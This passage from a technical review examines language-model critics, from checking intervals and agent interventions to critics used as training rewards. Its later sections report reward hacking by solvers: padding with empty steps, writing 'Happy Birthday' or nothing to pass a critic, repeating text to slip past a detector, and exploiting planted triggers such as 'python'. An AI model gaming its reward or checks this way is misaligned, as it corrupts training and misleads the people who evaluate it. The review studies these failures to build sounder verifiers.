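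Even with a single reading, the trained critic had a higher harmonic mean on the same 94 proofs than GPT-5.5-xhigh (79.1 versus 70.6). However, Kong and colleagues kept these proofs out of training but do not say that they excluded other proofs of the same problems. If training included such proofs, the critic may already have learned where attempts at these problems tend to go wrong.

OPV, an earlier critic from some of the same researchers, was trained on expert labels that mark only the first error in a solution. It judges a summary of a long solution rather than every line of the full trace, and experts label the cases on which the current critic is least certain. Its developers report that it beat much larger open models on their own test. The AdvancedMathBench critic differs from OPV in its base model, data and type of proof, so comparing the two would not show whether labeling errors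 beyond the first helps.

### Which criticisms to match

An expert's notes may contain several criticisms of unequal importance. Wang and colleagues compared ways of deciding automatically whether a critique was sound, using 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. A model either judged the critique directly or measured how well its criticisms matched a person's. The match counted either every criticism or only the core ones.

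| Model doing the checking | Direct judgement | Match with all criticisms | Match with core criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 85.7% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% |

The matches in this table use the F1 score, which penalises both missing and extra criticisms. Matching the core criticisms worked better for the two stronger models, but by only three critiques for Gemini and four for GPT-5-mini. Gemini did best, at 93.9%, when it measured only how many of the person's criticisms the critique covered. In training, however, the critic exploited this measure by producing more and more criticisms to cover the person's list, and its verdicts got worse.

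The researchers therefore used the core criticisms and the F1 score to train a critic of general responses. The critic earned a basic reward for choosing the better response and a bonus if its critique also matched the human-written one closely enough. Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training examples came with human critiques. For the rest, the researchers used another model to predict the bonus, and they kept retraining that model as the critic changed. Without retraining, its predictions became less accurate as the critic's training went on.

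Across seven tests, the 7-billion-parameter critic chose the better response 63.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for a version without the bonus. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven results.) The critic did slightly worse, at 62.8%, when it could earn the bonus despite choosing the wrong response.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were more useful by having Gemini 2.5 Pro revise responses using only the feedback in them. In a coding test, 82.3% of the revised programs were correct with critiques from the version without the bonus, and 87.2% were correct with critiques from the full version. On competition maths, the figures were 67.0% and 68.4%. These results are better evidence of improved explanations than a higher match score, because a critique can resemble a person's without being useful for revision.

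### Explanation, location and time to think

Critics that write explanations may do better because explaining an error helps them judge it, but they also get more computation before they give a verdict. The comparison in *Critic-CoT* can't separate the two effects, because the critics that gave bare verdicts couldn't write out any reasoning first. The AdvancedMathBench experiment controls for this better, since the critic writes an assessment under both rewards, and the remaining difference was 2.6 points in the harmonic mean.

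Even that difference may not come from the explanations. The grader gives credit for an error only if the critic names both the right step and the right reason. A reward for the location alone might have worked as well, and it would require much less work from the experts. Kong and colleagues also did not train a critic on the repaired proofs with a reward for the verdict alone, so it is unclear whether the reward for reasons would matter more or less once the training data are balanced.

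A clearer test would be to train three critics from the same model on the same proofs. The first would earn a reward for the verdict, the second for the verdict and location, and the third for the verdict, location and reason. All three should be able to write at any length before answering. Experts who had no part in setting the rewards could then grade the critiques, and a separate model could use the critiques to try to repair the proofs. If the third critic only matched the second on verdicts but led to more successful repairs, training critics to give reasons would be worthwhile when someone has to fix the proof, but not when the critic only has to accept or reject it.

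## Experiments on what unit to check and how often

A developer who has a critic still has to decide how often to call it, how large a piece of the solution to give it, how much detail to ask for and how finely it should score. Most of the experiments below keep the critic fixed and vary one of these choices, but few hold the others constant.

### From best-of-N to beam search

Having the critic choose among N finished solutions, as in many of the earlier experiments, is called best-of-N selection. In beam search, the solver writes several versions of the next step, the critic scores each partial solution, and only the best few continue. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, treat these as the two ends of one scale. Their method, VG-Search, has an adjustable checking interval g, the number of steps between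 one call to the critic and the next. It starts with B₁ × B₂ candidate beginnings and then repeats three operations:

1. The critic scores every candidate and keeps the best B₁.
2. The solver extends each of these by g − 1 steps.
3. The solver writes B₂ versions of the next step for each.

When g is 1, the second operation disappears and the method is ordinary beam search. The computing cost of a search for solutions of L steps is

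2 × B₁ × (L ÷ g) × [T × (g − 1 + B₂) × P₁ + α × B₂ × P₂]

where T is the number of tokens in a step, P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of parameters in the solver and the critic, and α reflects how much work the critic does per call. With 12-step solutions and B₁ and B₂ both at 4, the formula gives:

| Checking interval | Steps written | Calls to the critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 192 |
| 3 | 96 | 64 |
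| 12 | 60 | 16 |

Longer intervals reduce the number of steps written as well as the number of checks, because the solver branches less often and discards less. The experiment therefore changes the amount of branching along with the interval. The longest interval also isn't quite best-of-N, although the paper says it is. Sixteen independent solutions would take 192 steps, not 60.

The formula probably underestimates how much compute frequent checks take. Chen and colleagues set α to 1, as if the critic processed a single token per call, but a critic has to read at least the newest step.

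### How long the interval can be

The best interval between checks depended on the solver. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best when a small critic checked it every three steps. Chen and colleagues report that its peak accuracy was about 4 points higher than with a check at every step. Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker solver with no special training in mathematics, did best with a check at every step. A third solver, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had a larger critic and did best with a check every two steps.

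The 4-point gap may be overstated. Elsewhere in the paper, even a version of VG-Search that used the test answers to choose its intervals peaked at 90.8%, compared with 89.3% for beam search. The saving in computation is more convincing. Checking every three steps reached about 88% with a quarter of the computation that checking every step needed to reach 87.5%.

One reason for the saving is that many checks added almost no new information. More than half the time, a critic's score changed by less than 1% of its range over two steps. The solver's line breaks could be dividing the reasoning too finely, or the critic's score could be failing to change when the reasoning goes wrong. The paper favours the first explanation, but the second is hard to rule out because a critic from the same Skywork series did badly on the hardest ProcessBench set.

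Problem difficulty had mixed effects on the best checking interval. Within MATH-500, harder problems needed more frequent checks. But on AIME problems, which are harder still, all three solvers tended to do better with longer intervals once they had a moderate budget. Chen and colleagues suggest that AIME problems benefit from wider exploration, or that the critic's step scores are less reliable on them. Larger budgets also favoured longer intervals, whereas Krasniqi and colleagues' theoretical model predicts that they favour finer checking.

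Compute saved by checking less often was better used for a larger critic than for more branches. With a large compute budget, a 7-billion-parameter critic called every two steps beat a 1.5-billion-parameter critic called at every step, but with a small budget the larger critic did worse.

Chen and colleagues then chose the interval separately for each difficulty level, using 250 other problems to tune it. With 64 candidates per problem, this method reached 90.1% with about half the computation of the alternatives. Beam search scored 87.0%, best-of-N 87.6%, and a variant of beam search that keeps more diverse candidates 89.2%. The lead over this variant is four or five problems. The method also relied on the test's difficulty labels, which a new problem wouldn't have.

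These results come from small models of 2024 and early 2025, so there is no particular reason to prefer three now. A later comparison of checking finished solutions with checking each step was less favourable to checking midway. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) used a newer critic, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on 23 sets of maths problems. Choosing the best of eight finished solutions gave an average accuracy of 72.7%. Beam search gave 71.9%, a difference that could be chance, and generated considerably more tokens. When the solver always took the next step that the critic scored highest, choosing from 20 options instead of 6 didn't help.

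The critic's scores correlated at about 0.5 with the correctness of the final answer near the end of a solution, but at only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues take this as a sign that the critic assigns credit badly. Some of this gap would exist even with a perfect critic, because a solver can still make a mistake after a correct start. The cause hardly matters for a search, which has to discard candidates using the evidence available at the time.

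### Choosing which actions to check

A coding agent is a model that fixes software by reading files, editing them and running commands. Each of these actions is a step, and a bad one can lead to a long series of unproductive ones. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) asked whether a critic should examine every action or only some.

Their critic, trained from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B, first scores the action the agent proposes. The agent goes ahead unless the score falls below a threshold, in which case it proposes alternatives and the critic picks one. They tested this method on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests, each with hidden tests for the fix. Costs in the table are relative to the agent working alone and leave out the cost of running the small critic.

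| What the critic checks | MiniMax-M2.7 solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Three finished attempts | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Every action, using the agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Every action, using untrained Qwen3.5-4B | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Selected actions, using untrained Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 1.20 | 73.6% | 1.17 |
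| Selected actions, using the trained critic | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

The agents solved more tasks, at a much lower cost, when the critic checked selectively than when it checked everything. The fairest comparison is between the two rows with the untrained critic, where the gap is about three tasks for one agent and five for the other. Many of the gaps in the table are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but the difference in cost is far too large to be noise.

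Zou and colleagues also varied the threshold on 202 tasks whose outcomes tended to differ between runs. The agent alone solved 68.5%. With a simpler version of the trained critic, it solved 72.3% when the critic intervened on 0.47% of actions and 67.2% when it intervened on all of them. This 5-point drop is the clearest sign that frequent intervention can do harm. The 3.8-point gain over the agent alone is less convincing, because the lower rate is roughly one intervention for every four tasks and the agent's own score varied by about 3.5 points between runs.

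The trained critic did worse when it was used more, perhaps because its training differed from its use. It had learned from sets of clearly different actions proposed by both weak and strong models, but in use all the alternatives come from one agent and may differ only slightly. Zou and colleagues suggest that training taught the critic to recognise when an action was doubtful without making it much better at choosing between nearly equal ones. Consistent with this, results improved when the small critic decided when to intervene and the much larger MiniMax-M2.7 chose the action.

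Results also depended on which steps the critic checked. In single runs with MiniMax-M2.7 as its own critic, the agent solved 75.0% of tasks when the critic checked every fifth step, slightly less than with no checking. It solved 76.6% when the critic checked only the closing phase, the 4% of steps when the agent is about to submit its work. These two results differ by eight tasks, so the ranking is tentative. The agent solved only about 70% when the researchers told it that a critic would choose among its proposals and asked it to make them diverse. The request itself seems to have disrupted the agent's work, especially as it moved from exploring the code to repairing it.

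### Comments on every step or on the answer

A critic's written feedback can also be more or less detailed while the checking interval stays the same. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) tests the effect of this detail with a method called VPS. One model writes a solution, a second comments on its steps, and the first rewrites the solution, for up to four rounds. In the comparison condition, based on an earlier method called Reflexion, the second model may comment only on the final answer.

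| Test | One attempt, no critic | Vote among five attempts | Comments on the answer | Comments on each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 92.8% | 89.9% | 86.4% | 94.9% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 26.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| LiveCodeBench V6 (programming) | not given | 41.7% | 37.9% | 50.0% |

With versions of GPT-5.4 in both roles, comments on each step score 8.5, 10.0 and 12.1 points higher. That they score higher in all three subjects is some evidence of a real advantage. But each figure comes from a single run, the AIME has 30 problems, and the last column shows the best result among four numbers of rounds. After one round, step comments scored 63.3% on the AIME, well below the 80.0% for comments on the answer.

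The AIME baseline also looks wrong. If a model gets 26.7% of problems right on average, five attempts should include a right answer on at most about 79% of problems, so a vote among five can't be expected to reach 88.9%. The single attempts must have run under some handicap, perhaps a tight limit on length, so the 63-point improvement the paper claims over them is weak evidence about critiques. The comparison between the two kinds of comment doesn't depend on that baseline.

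With open models, step comments often lowered the solver's score. Nemotron-3-Super scored 90.2% on the AIME without comments and at best 80.0% with comments from GLM-5.1, which is only slightly stronger. On GPQA, the same pair fell from 79.2% to 61.1%. Chen concludes that the critic has to be clearly better than the solver, and reports a correlation of 0.90 between that advantage and the improvement. However, the largest improvement came from the pair with the doubtful baseline, in which the solver and critic had equal scores.

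### Rejecting a proof on one objection

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that taking a majority vote over several readings of a proof hardly helps. They instead reject a proof if any reading finds an error, the same rule that Kong and colleagues used for the eight-pass version of their critic.

Suppose a critic has a 30% chance of detecting a subtle error on each reading. Over seven independent readings, it will detect the error in a majority of them about 13% of the time, but in at least one 92% of the time. Flagging an error whenever any one reading reports it depends on false reports being rare, because each extra reading is another chance to produce one.

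Huang and colleagues compared three ways of using the critic's readings. The simple version reads the whole proof n times. The vertical version divides the proof into short chunks and has the critic concentrate on one chunk per reading. The progressive version reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. It can therefore catch obvious errors in one reading, and it closely examines only the proofs that pass the earlier readings. The progressive version was the most accurate and the most efficient of the three.

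On 300 graded solutions to Olympiad-level problems, GPT-5-mini accepted 92.3% of valid proofs in a single reading and rejected about 68% of flawed ones (inferred from the harmonic mean of the two rates). With up to seven progressive readings, it accepted 85.7% of valid proofs and rejected 84.2% of flawed ones, which raised the harmonic mean from 78.0 to 84.9.

The fall in accepted proofs looks like the price of strictness, but some of it may come from the labels. The researchers reviewed cases in which a critic had rejected a proof that the test counted as valid:

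| Critic | Critical error | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

More than half of these supposed false alarms from the three stronger critics pointed to critical errors that the original markers had missed, while nearly all of those from Qwen3-30B-A3B were nonsense. Tests of this kind can therefore underrate strong critics. Rejecting on a single objection works well only with a critic whose objections are usually real.

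The review covered only disagreements where the critic was stricter, so corrections could only favor the critic. The reviewers had also read the critic's objection before deciding. Even so, 27 critical errors in 50 cases is too many to attribute to these biases.

The method also helped Gemini 3 Pro solve problems. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it scored 13 of 42 points unaided, 17 when it revised its proofs after 12 simple readings per round, and 22 with progressive readings. The progressive version used about a quarter fewer tokens than the simple one. One attempt at each of six problems is limited evidence, but the researchers saw a similar efficiency advantage on 12 harder problems that they ran three times.

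### Pieces that make sense by themselves

A critic may be unable to judge one piece of a proof without seeing the rest. If it sees Mira's problem but only step 4 of the pen solution, 18 − 12 = 6, it can pass the step as correct arithmetic or object that nothing explains the 12, but either way it misses the misread discount. For this reason, Nie and colleagues show the critic the full problem and solution at every level of splitting.

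*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* instead uses a model to rewrite the proof as self-contained blocks, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. Step 3 would become a block with the premises "the pens cost £18" and "an order of five or more gets £2 off" and the conclusion "the discount is £12", so the contradiction would be visible within the block.

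The critic judges each block assuming that the earlier results the block uses are true. Another call, the calibrator, reviews all the objections and decides which ones count. The system also compares each block with the original proof, because the rewriting could hide an error by repairing it.

In one of the paper's examples, a solution to an Olympiad problem proves that a set cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. Later it treats this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The critic noticed the error when the two statements were side by side in one block.

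On Hard2Verify with GPT-5.4 mini, the method and an ordinary prompt each found around 90% of the errors after eight runs, but the method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps. A harder test used 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. The method found more of these known errors, though both approaches missed roughly 40% after eight runs. On 16 research-level proofs reviewed by mathematicians, a single run of the method with GPT-5.5 found 66% of 24 errors, compared with 54% for the ordinary prompt, a difference of about three errors.

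The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

- A critic that judged each original step with the full solution in view made fewer false objections but missed more errors. It took about 56 calls per solution to find as many as the ordinary prompt found in one.
- A critic that judged each step without the rest of the solution was worse on both counts. (It was bound to lose some points, since Hard2Verify also marks steps wrong for relying on an earlier error.)
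- Without the calibrator's judgement, the system did worse than the ordinary prompt.
- With the rewritten proof but no separate checks of its blocks, it still did better than the ordinary prompt.

Splitting a solution into small units was therefore not enough to improve checking, and part of the benefit came from stating the argument more explicitly. A typical solution became about ten blocks, so each run needs at least ten calls, compared with one for the ordinary prompt.

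### A finer score

Scores can also be too coarse to separate two candidates. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, which an agent carries out through the command line. With ordinary scores, 26.7% of the comparisons were ties.

Their remedy is to use the probabilities behind the score. Before a model writes a score, it gives every possible score a probability, and the expected score is

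Σ (probability of each score × its value)

Suppose a critic gives attempt A a 60% chance of scoring 5 and a 40% chance of scoring 4, and attempt B a 55% chance of scoring 5 and a 45% chance of scoring 4. The attempts tie on most likely score, which is 5 for both, but A has the higher expected score, 4.60 compared with 4.55.

The researchers also replaced the usual five-point scale with a 20-point one. They ran one comparison 100 times, between a correct attempt to speed up a database query and an attempt that never checked its result against the real database:

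| Scoring method | Correct attempt ahead | Tie | Flawed attempt ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 1 to 20 | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking the ties at random would have put the correct attempt ahead about 56 times, so the finer scores do contain extra information. But the coarse critic never preferred the flawed attempt, and its ties showed which cases it couldn't decide, which the finer scores hide. Someone who could send tied cases to a better judge might prefer the coarse critic.

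Across many pairs, using 20 score levels raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%, and repeating the evaluation 16 times raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Splitting the question into three criteria also helped. The criteria were whether the attempt met the task's requirements, whether its output had the right form, and whether its logs were free of signs of failure. Each criterion alone gave 75.2–76.4% accuracy, and the three together gave 78.3%. Some of that gain may come from averaging three evaluations rather than from using different criteria.

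Using all three refinements to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised its Terminal-Bench score from 83.1% to 86.5%. Always choosing the best attempt would have given 92.1%. Results on coding tasks depend on the setting. Kwok and colleagues report a rise from 76.1% to 78.2% on SWE-Bench Verified when choosing among attempts by three different models. Zou and colleagues gained only 0.4 points when they used the method to choose among three attempts by MiniMax-M2.7, with the same model as critic.

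### When frequent checking pays

Much of the disagreement between these experiments is due to differences in how often the solver is wrong. Suppose a critic catches 70% of wrong actions and objects to 10% of right ones. If 30% of an agent's actions are wrong, the critic raises 21 justified objections and 7 unjustified ones per 100 actions, which helps the agent. If only 3% are wrong, it raises about 2 justified objections and 10 unjustified ones, so it mostly interrupts the agent.

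That would explain why regular checks worked well in *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Its small critics gave six coding agents general advice every 5 or 10 steps, raising their solve rates by 5.6 to 16.0 points. One of the agents, Qwen3-32B, solved only 8.8% of SWE-Bench Verified without a critic, compared with MiniMax-M2.7's 75.5%. The quality of the advice also mattered, since untrained critics on the same schedule did worse with all six agents.

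Interruptions can worsen an agent's performance, even apart from bad advice. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), an agent answered 57.0% of a set of research questions correctly without interventions. Intervening at a random 20% of steps lowered this to 48.3%, and at 50% of steps to 41.7%. Even with a trained critic at its best setting, the agent answered only 54.0% correctly. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) compared nine rules for deciding when to intervene and found that agents tended to do worse under rules that intervened more often, with a correlation of −0.77. In *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026), an earlier critic intervened 284 times on coding tasks, but only three interventions were judged helpful. The critic rescued one task and spoiled six.

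The timing of a critic's comment matters most just before a mistake becomes hard to correct. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes airline bookings in which a comment at step 2 can keep an agent from pursuing the wrong database record, while the same comment at step 3 may come too late. But a later comment is sometimes better. On a question-answering test, moving the critic's one comment from step 3 to step 4 raised the success rate from 17.8% to 30.9%.

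A weak critic can help identify which steps need a more reliable check. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), a weak critic looked at every step of a sudoku solution and passed only the doubtful ones to a reliable checker. This reduced calls to the reliable checker by 46%, with accuracy of 43.1%, compared with 44.2% when the reliable checker examined every step.

Checking a finished proof in small pieces can't distract the solver, which has already stopped writing. It still takes computation and can produce invented errors, but it is worth trying whenever the critic can see the context each piece depends on and something filters its objections. Frequent checks while the solver is still working make sense in far fewer cases, when the solver often goes wrong, the critic can judge unfinished work, and a mistake would be hard to undo. A strong solver with a large budget will usually do better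 with a few well-placed checks or one careful reading at the end.

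## Experiments using critics as the reward in training

In the previous section's experiments, a critic could change what a solver wrote but not the solver itself. When a critic supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, training moves the solver towards whatever the critic scores highly, including solutions it scores highly by mistake.

In a common method called GRPO, the solver writes several solutions to each problem, the critic scores them, and each solution gets the training signal

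(its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes solutions with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. Suppose a solver makes eight attempts at a problem, all wrong, and the critic rejects seven but accepts one. On a fixed test, that true negative rate of 88% would be respectable. In training, the accepted solution gets a signal of +2.6 and the others get −0.4 each, so the solver learns only to write more solutions like the one the critic wrongly accepted. The next batch will contain more of them, and the critic's true negative rate will fall even though the critic hasn't changed.

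### Paying for empty steps

When a critic scores each step, the credit for a step is usually the sum of the scores from that step to the end. As the theory discussed earlier suggests, a solver can raise this sum by padding its solution with empty steps. For example, if a critic gives 0.9 to any step that looks fine, adding "Let us read the offer carefully" raises the credit for every earlier step by 0.9.

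| Solution to Mira's problem | Step scores | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, three steps | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Correct, plus three empty steps | 0.9 six times | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Discount misread | 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Discount misread, plus three empty steps | 0.9 four times, 0.1, 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.1 |

The sum scores the padded wrong solution well above the short correct one. Scoring by the weakest step removes the incentive to pad, because an extra step can lower the lowest score but never raise it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that solvers trained on step rewards often do pad their solutions, repeating early steps known to earn partial credit. The paper's reward deducts 0.3 from a solution that repeats itself without reaching the exact answer.

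Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, turned the weakest-step rule into a training method called PURE. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get nothing. In practice they approximate this by reweighting each score r:

r* = r × e^(−r/T) ÷ Σ e^(−rⱼ/T)

and then summing as usual. With T at 0.1, the scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4 become roughly 0, 0.095 and 0.019, which add up to 0.11, close to the minimum.

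One wrong solution from the training runs had three planning steps followed by six steps of working. Summing gave the first planning step a credit of +2.54, so training would have made that step more likely even though the solution failed. The weakest-step rule gave the same step −0.14 and put the largest penalty, −0.32, on the first wrong step.

The researchers trained a critic on PRM800K's human labels and used it to train three Qwen solvers on about 8,000 competition problems. With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 one solver, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was performing well below its starting level. The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved with each of the other rewards.

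| Reward | Average of five tests | AMC 2023 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Final answers | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Critic, weakest step | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| Critic, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 82.5 | 46.0 |

(The paper gives the critic's average as 49.3, which doesn't match the critic's five results.) Using the critic alone as the reward worked as well as using final answers, without needing any answers. It also reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in only about 30% as many training steps. The apparent advantage of combining the two rewards comes almost entirely from AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems. The combination led by 2 to 4 points on the other two solvers, so it probably helps, but by less than the 5 points here.

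### "Happy Birthday"

These scores come from the best saved version of each solver. In the Qwen2.5-Math runs that used only the critic, the critic's reward kept rising after step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on the critic alone.

They describe three ways solvers gamed the critic. When rewards were summed, a solver wrote plans without ever solving the problem. Under one way of computing the training signal, solutions with more steps were at a disadvantage, so the solver put everything into one very long step, which left the critic no separate steps to judge. In the third case, the solver wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The critic could accept these outputs because they contain no mathematical errors and it reads from left to right, scoring each step without knowing whether anything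 follows.

This critic scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly better than the earlier critic trained on the same labels. ProcessBench couldn't have revealed the problem, because all its solutions are genuine attempts.

Adding final answers to the reward prevented the third kind of gaming but didn't make training safe in general. When the researchers doubled the weight of the critic's rewards, training collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker passed as correct. They tried giving such solutions no reward, but the solver learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

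### DeepSeek's reasons, and what came after

The best-known case against step critics in training comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers list process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons:

1. It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
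3. A learned critic inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the whole process.

"DeepSeek-R1: Incentivizing Reasoning Capability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning" reports that critics of single steps are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but that their benefit in large-scale training was too small to justify the added computation. For reasoning problems, the DeepSeek team used only rules that check the answer and its format, and training with these rules raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME. For general helpfulness, the team used a learned reward model, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

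The researchers give no measurements for the failed attempts and say these failures don't prove the approach can't work. The first reason applies only to critics that judge steps. The second is somewhat weaker now, since the best models judge steps far better than those available in early 2025. The third still holds, and DeepSeek has since accepted the extra work of repeatedly retraining a critic of whole proofs to train DeepSeekMath-V2's proof generator.

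Other developers have mostly added judgements of the reasoning to a trusted check of the outcome. *PRIME* (2026) compares a reward for the final answer alone with one that also depends on whether gpt-oss-120b judges the reasoning consistent. The second reward raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter solver and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter one. *PRIME* attributes the difference to lucky guesses, which a reward for the answer alone encourages.

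For coding agents, *Orchard* (2026) has a model read the agent's entire record and score how carefully the agent checked its own work, for instance by writing a test that reproduces the bug. This score is separate from whether the final fix passes. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the report on the model family from which Kong and colleagues trained their critic, uses the outcome to judge whether the agent solved the task and penalizes only the message that contains a clear-cut fault, such as a malformed output or a repeated tool call. *VeriGate* (2026) also treats the main problem as adding step scores without losing the reliability of the outcome check.

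In formal mathematics, a proof checker can replace the learned critic. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) takes its step rewards from Lean, which checks each step of a formal proof. This removes the risk that a solver will learn to write invalid steps that a critic accepts, but it doesn't guarantee that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

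### Errors a solver can learn to repeat

If every critic makes mistakes, developers need to know which mistakes ruin training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of this question. They searched three databases for work up to September 2026 and followed the references of four starting papers. They screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and kept studies that measured, analysed, reduced or exploited errors in an automatically computed reward. The sources of these rewards include rules that compare answers, tests that run code, and models acting as judges.

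Their main finding is that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning down. A simple theory predicts the speed from

J = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1

A critic with rates of 80% and 70% has a J of 0.5, so the solver should learn about half as fast as it would with a perfect critic. If J is 0, the solver learns nothing, and if J is below 0, the solver gets worse. In one study, the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards.

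Reward errors that the solver can learn to trigger are far more damaging than errors it can't. Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in the reward for arithmetic problems. When the reward accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean reward. When it accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the planted error gave the reward only half the time, the solver never exploited it. The damage depended on how often the solver already produced the trigger by chance, multiplied by how much more reward the trigger brought than a real attempt at the problem.

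Errors that nobody planted can have the same effect. One solver trained against a model judge ended up responding "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, because the judge tended to accept such openings. In another study, a small solver's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a process reward model supplied the reward for whole solutions.

Error rates still matter. In one reviewed study, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the solver worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Gupta and Joshi write in their discussion that the structure of the errors determines whether training stalls, collapses or only slows, and that the error rate determines how much harm they do within each case.

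Using a perfect check at some steps had limited benefit in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. Using one at every tenth step made the stall temporary instead of permanent. Preventing collapse required one at every second step, and even then the solver kept producing the trigger.

The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a solver used a Qwen model, few of the solvers had more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. Qwen models may also be unusual. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, but largely failed to help other model families. This is possibly because the Qwen model had already seen the test, since it could complete more than half of the problems from their first 60%. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong. Several central results also rest on a single run or a single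 pairing of solver and judge. Gupta and Joshi therefore compare only the direction of effects, not their size.

Most of the reviewed studies also use the final answer to judge whether a reward is correct. If the aim is sound reasoning, even a perfect answer checker wrongly rewards flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer, and a solver can learn to exploit this.

### Rewarding progress

Two years earlier, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, had proposed that a step's reward should measure something other than whether the step is correct. They reward its advantage, the change it makes in the chance of reaching the right answer, but estimate this with a second model, called the prover, which finishes the solution from each step. The reward for a step is

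Q + α × A

where Q is the solver's own chance of success after the step, A is the change in the prover's chance, and α sets the weight of progress.

The prover has to differ from the solver, because the solver's own progress adds nothing to what it already learns from outcomes. The prover also can't be too weak or too strong. Suppose the solver succeeds 20% of the time after a good step and 5% of the time after a bad one. If the prover is the solver given four tries, at least one try succeeds 59% of the time after the good step and 19% after the bad one, so the gap widens from 15 points to 40. With 128 tries, the prover almost always succeeds after either step, and the gap shrinks to about 0.1 points.

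Rewarding progress also removes the incentive to pad a solution, since an empty step doesn't change the chance of success and so gets an A of zero. When Setlur and colleagues instead rewarded a strong prover's chance of success itself, the solver learned only to rephrase the question. Every rephrasing got a high score because a strong prover could still solve the problem from it.

They trained Gemma solvers with 2 and 9 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Adding progress to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone, and the 2-billion-parameter solver reached the same accuracy about six times as fast. The smaller model was the better prover for both solvers, so a prover doesn't need to be stronger than the solver it helps. The solvers trained this way also found answers to problems that the original solver hadn't solved in 256 attempts, presumably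 because promising steps were rewarded even in solutions that failed.

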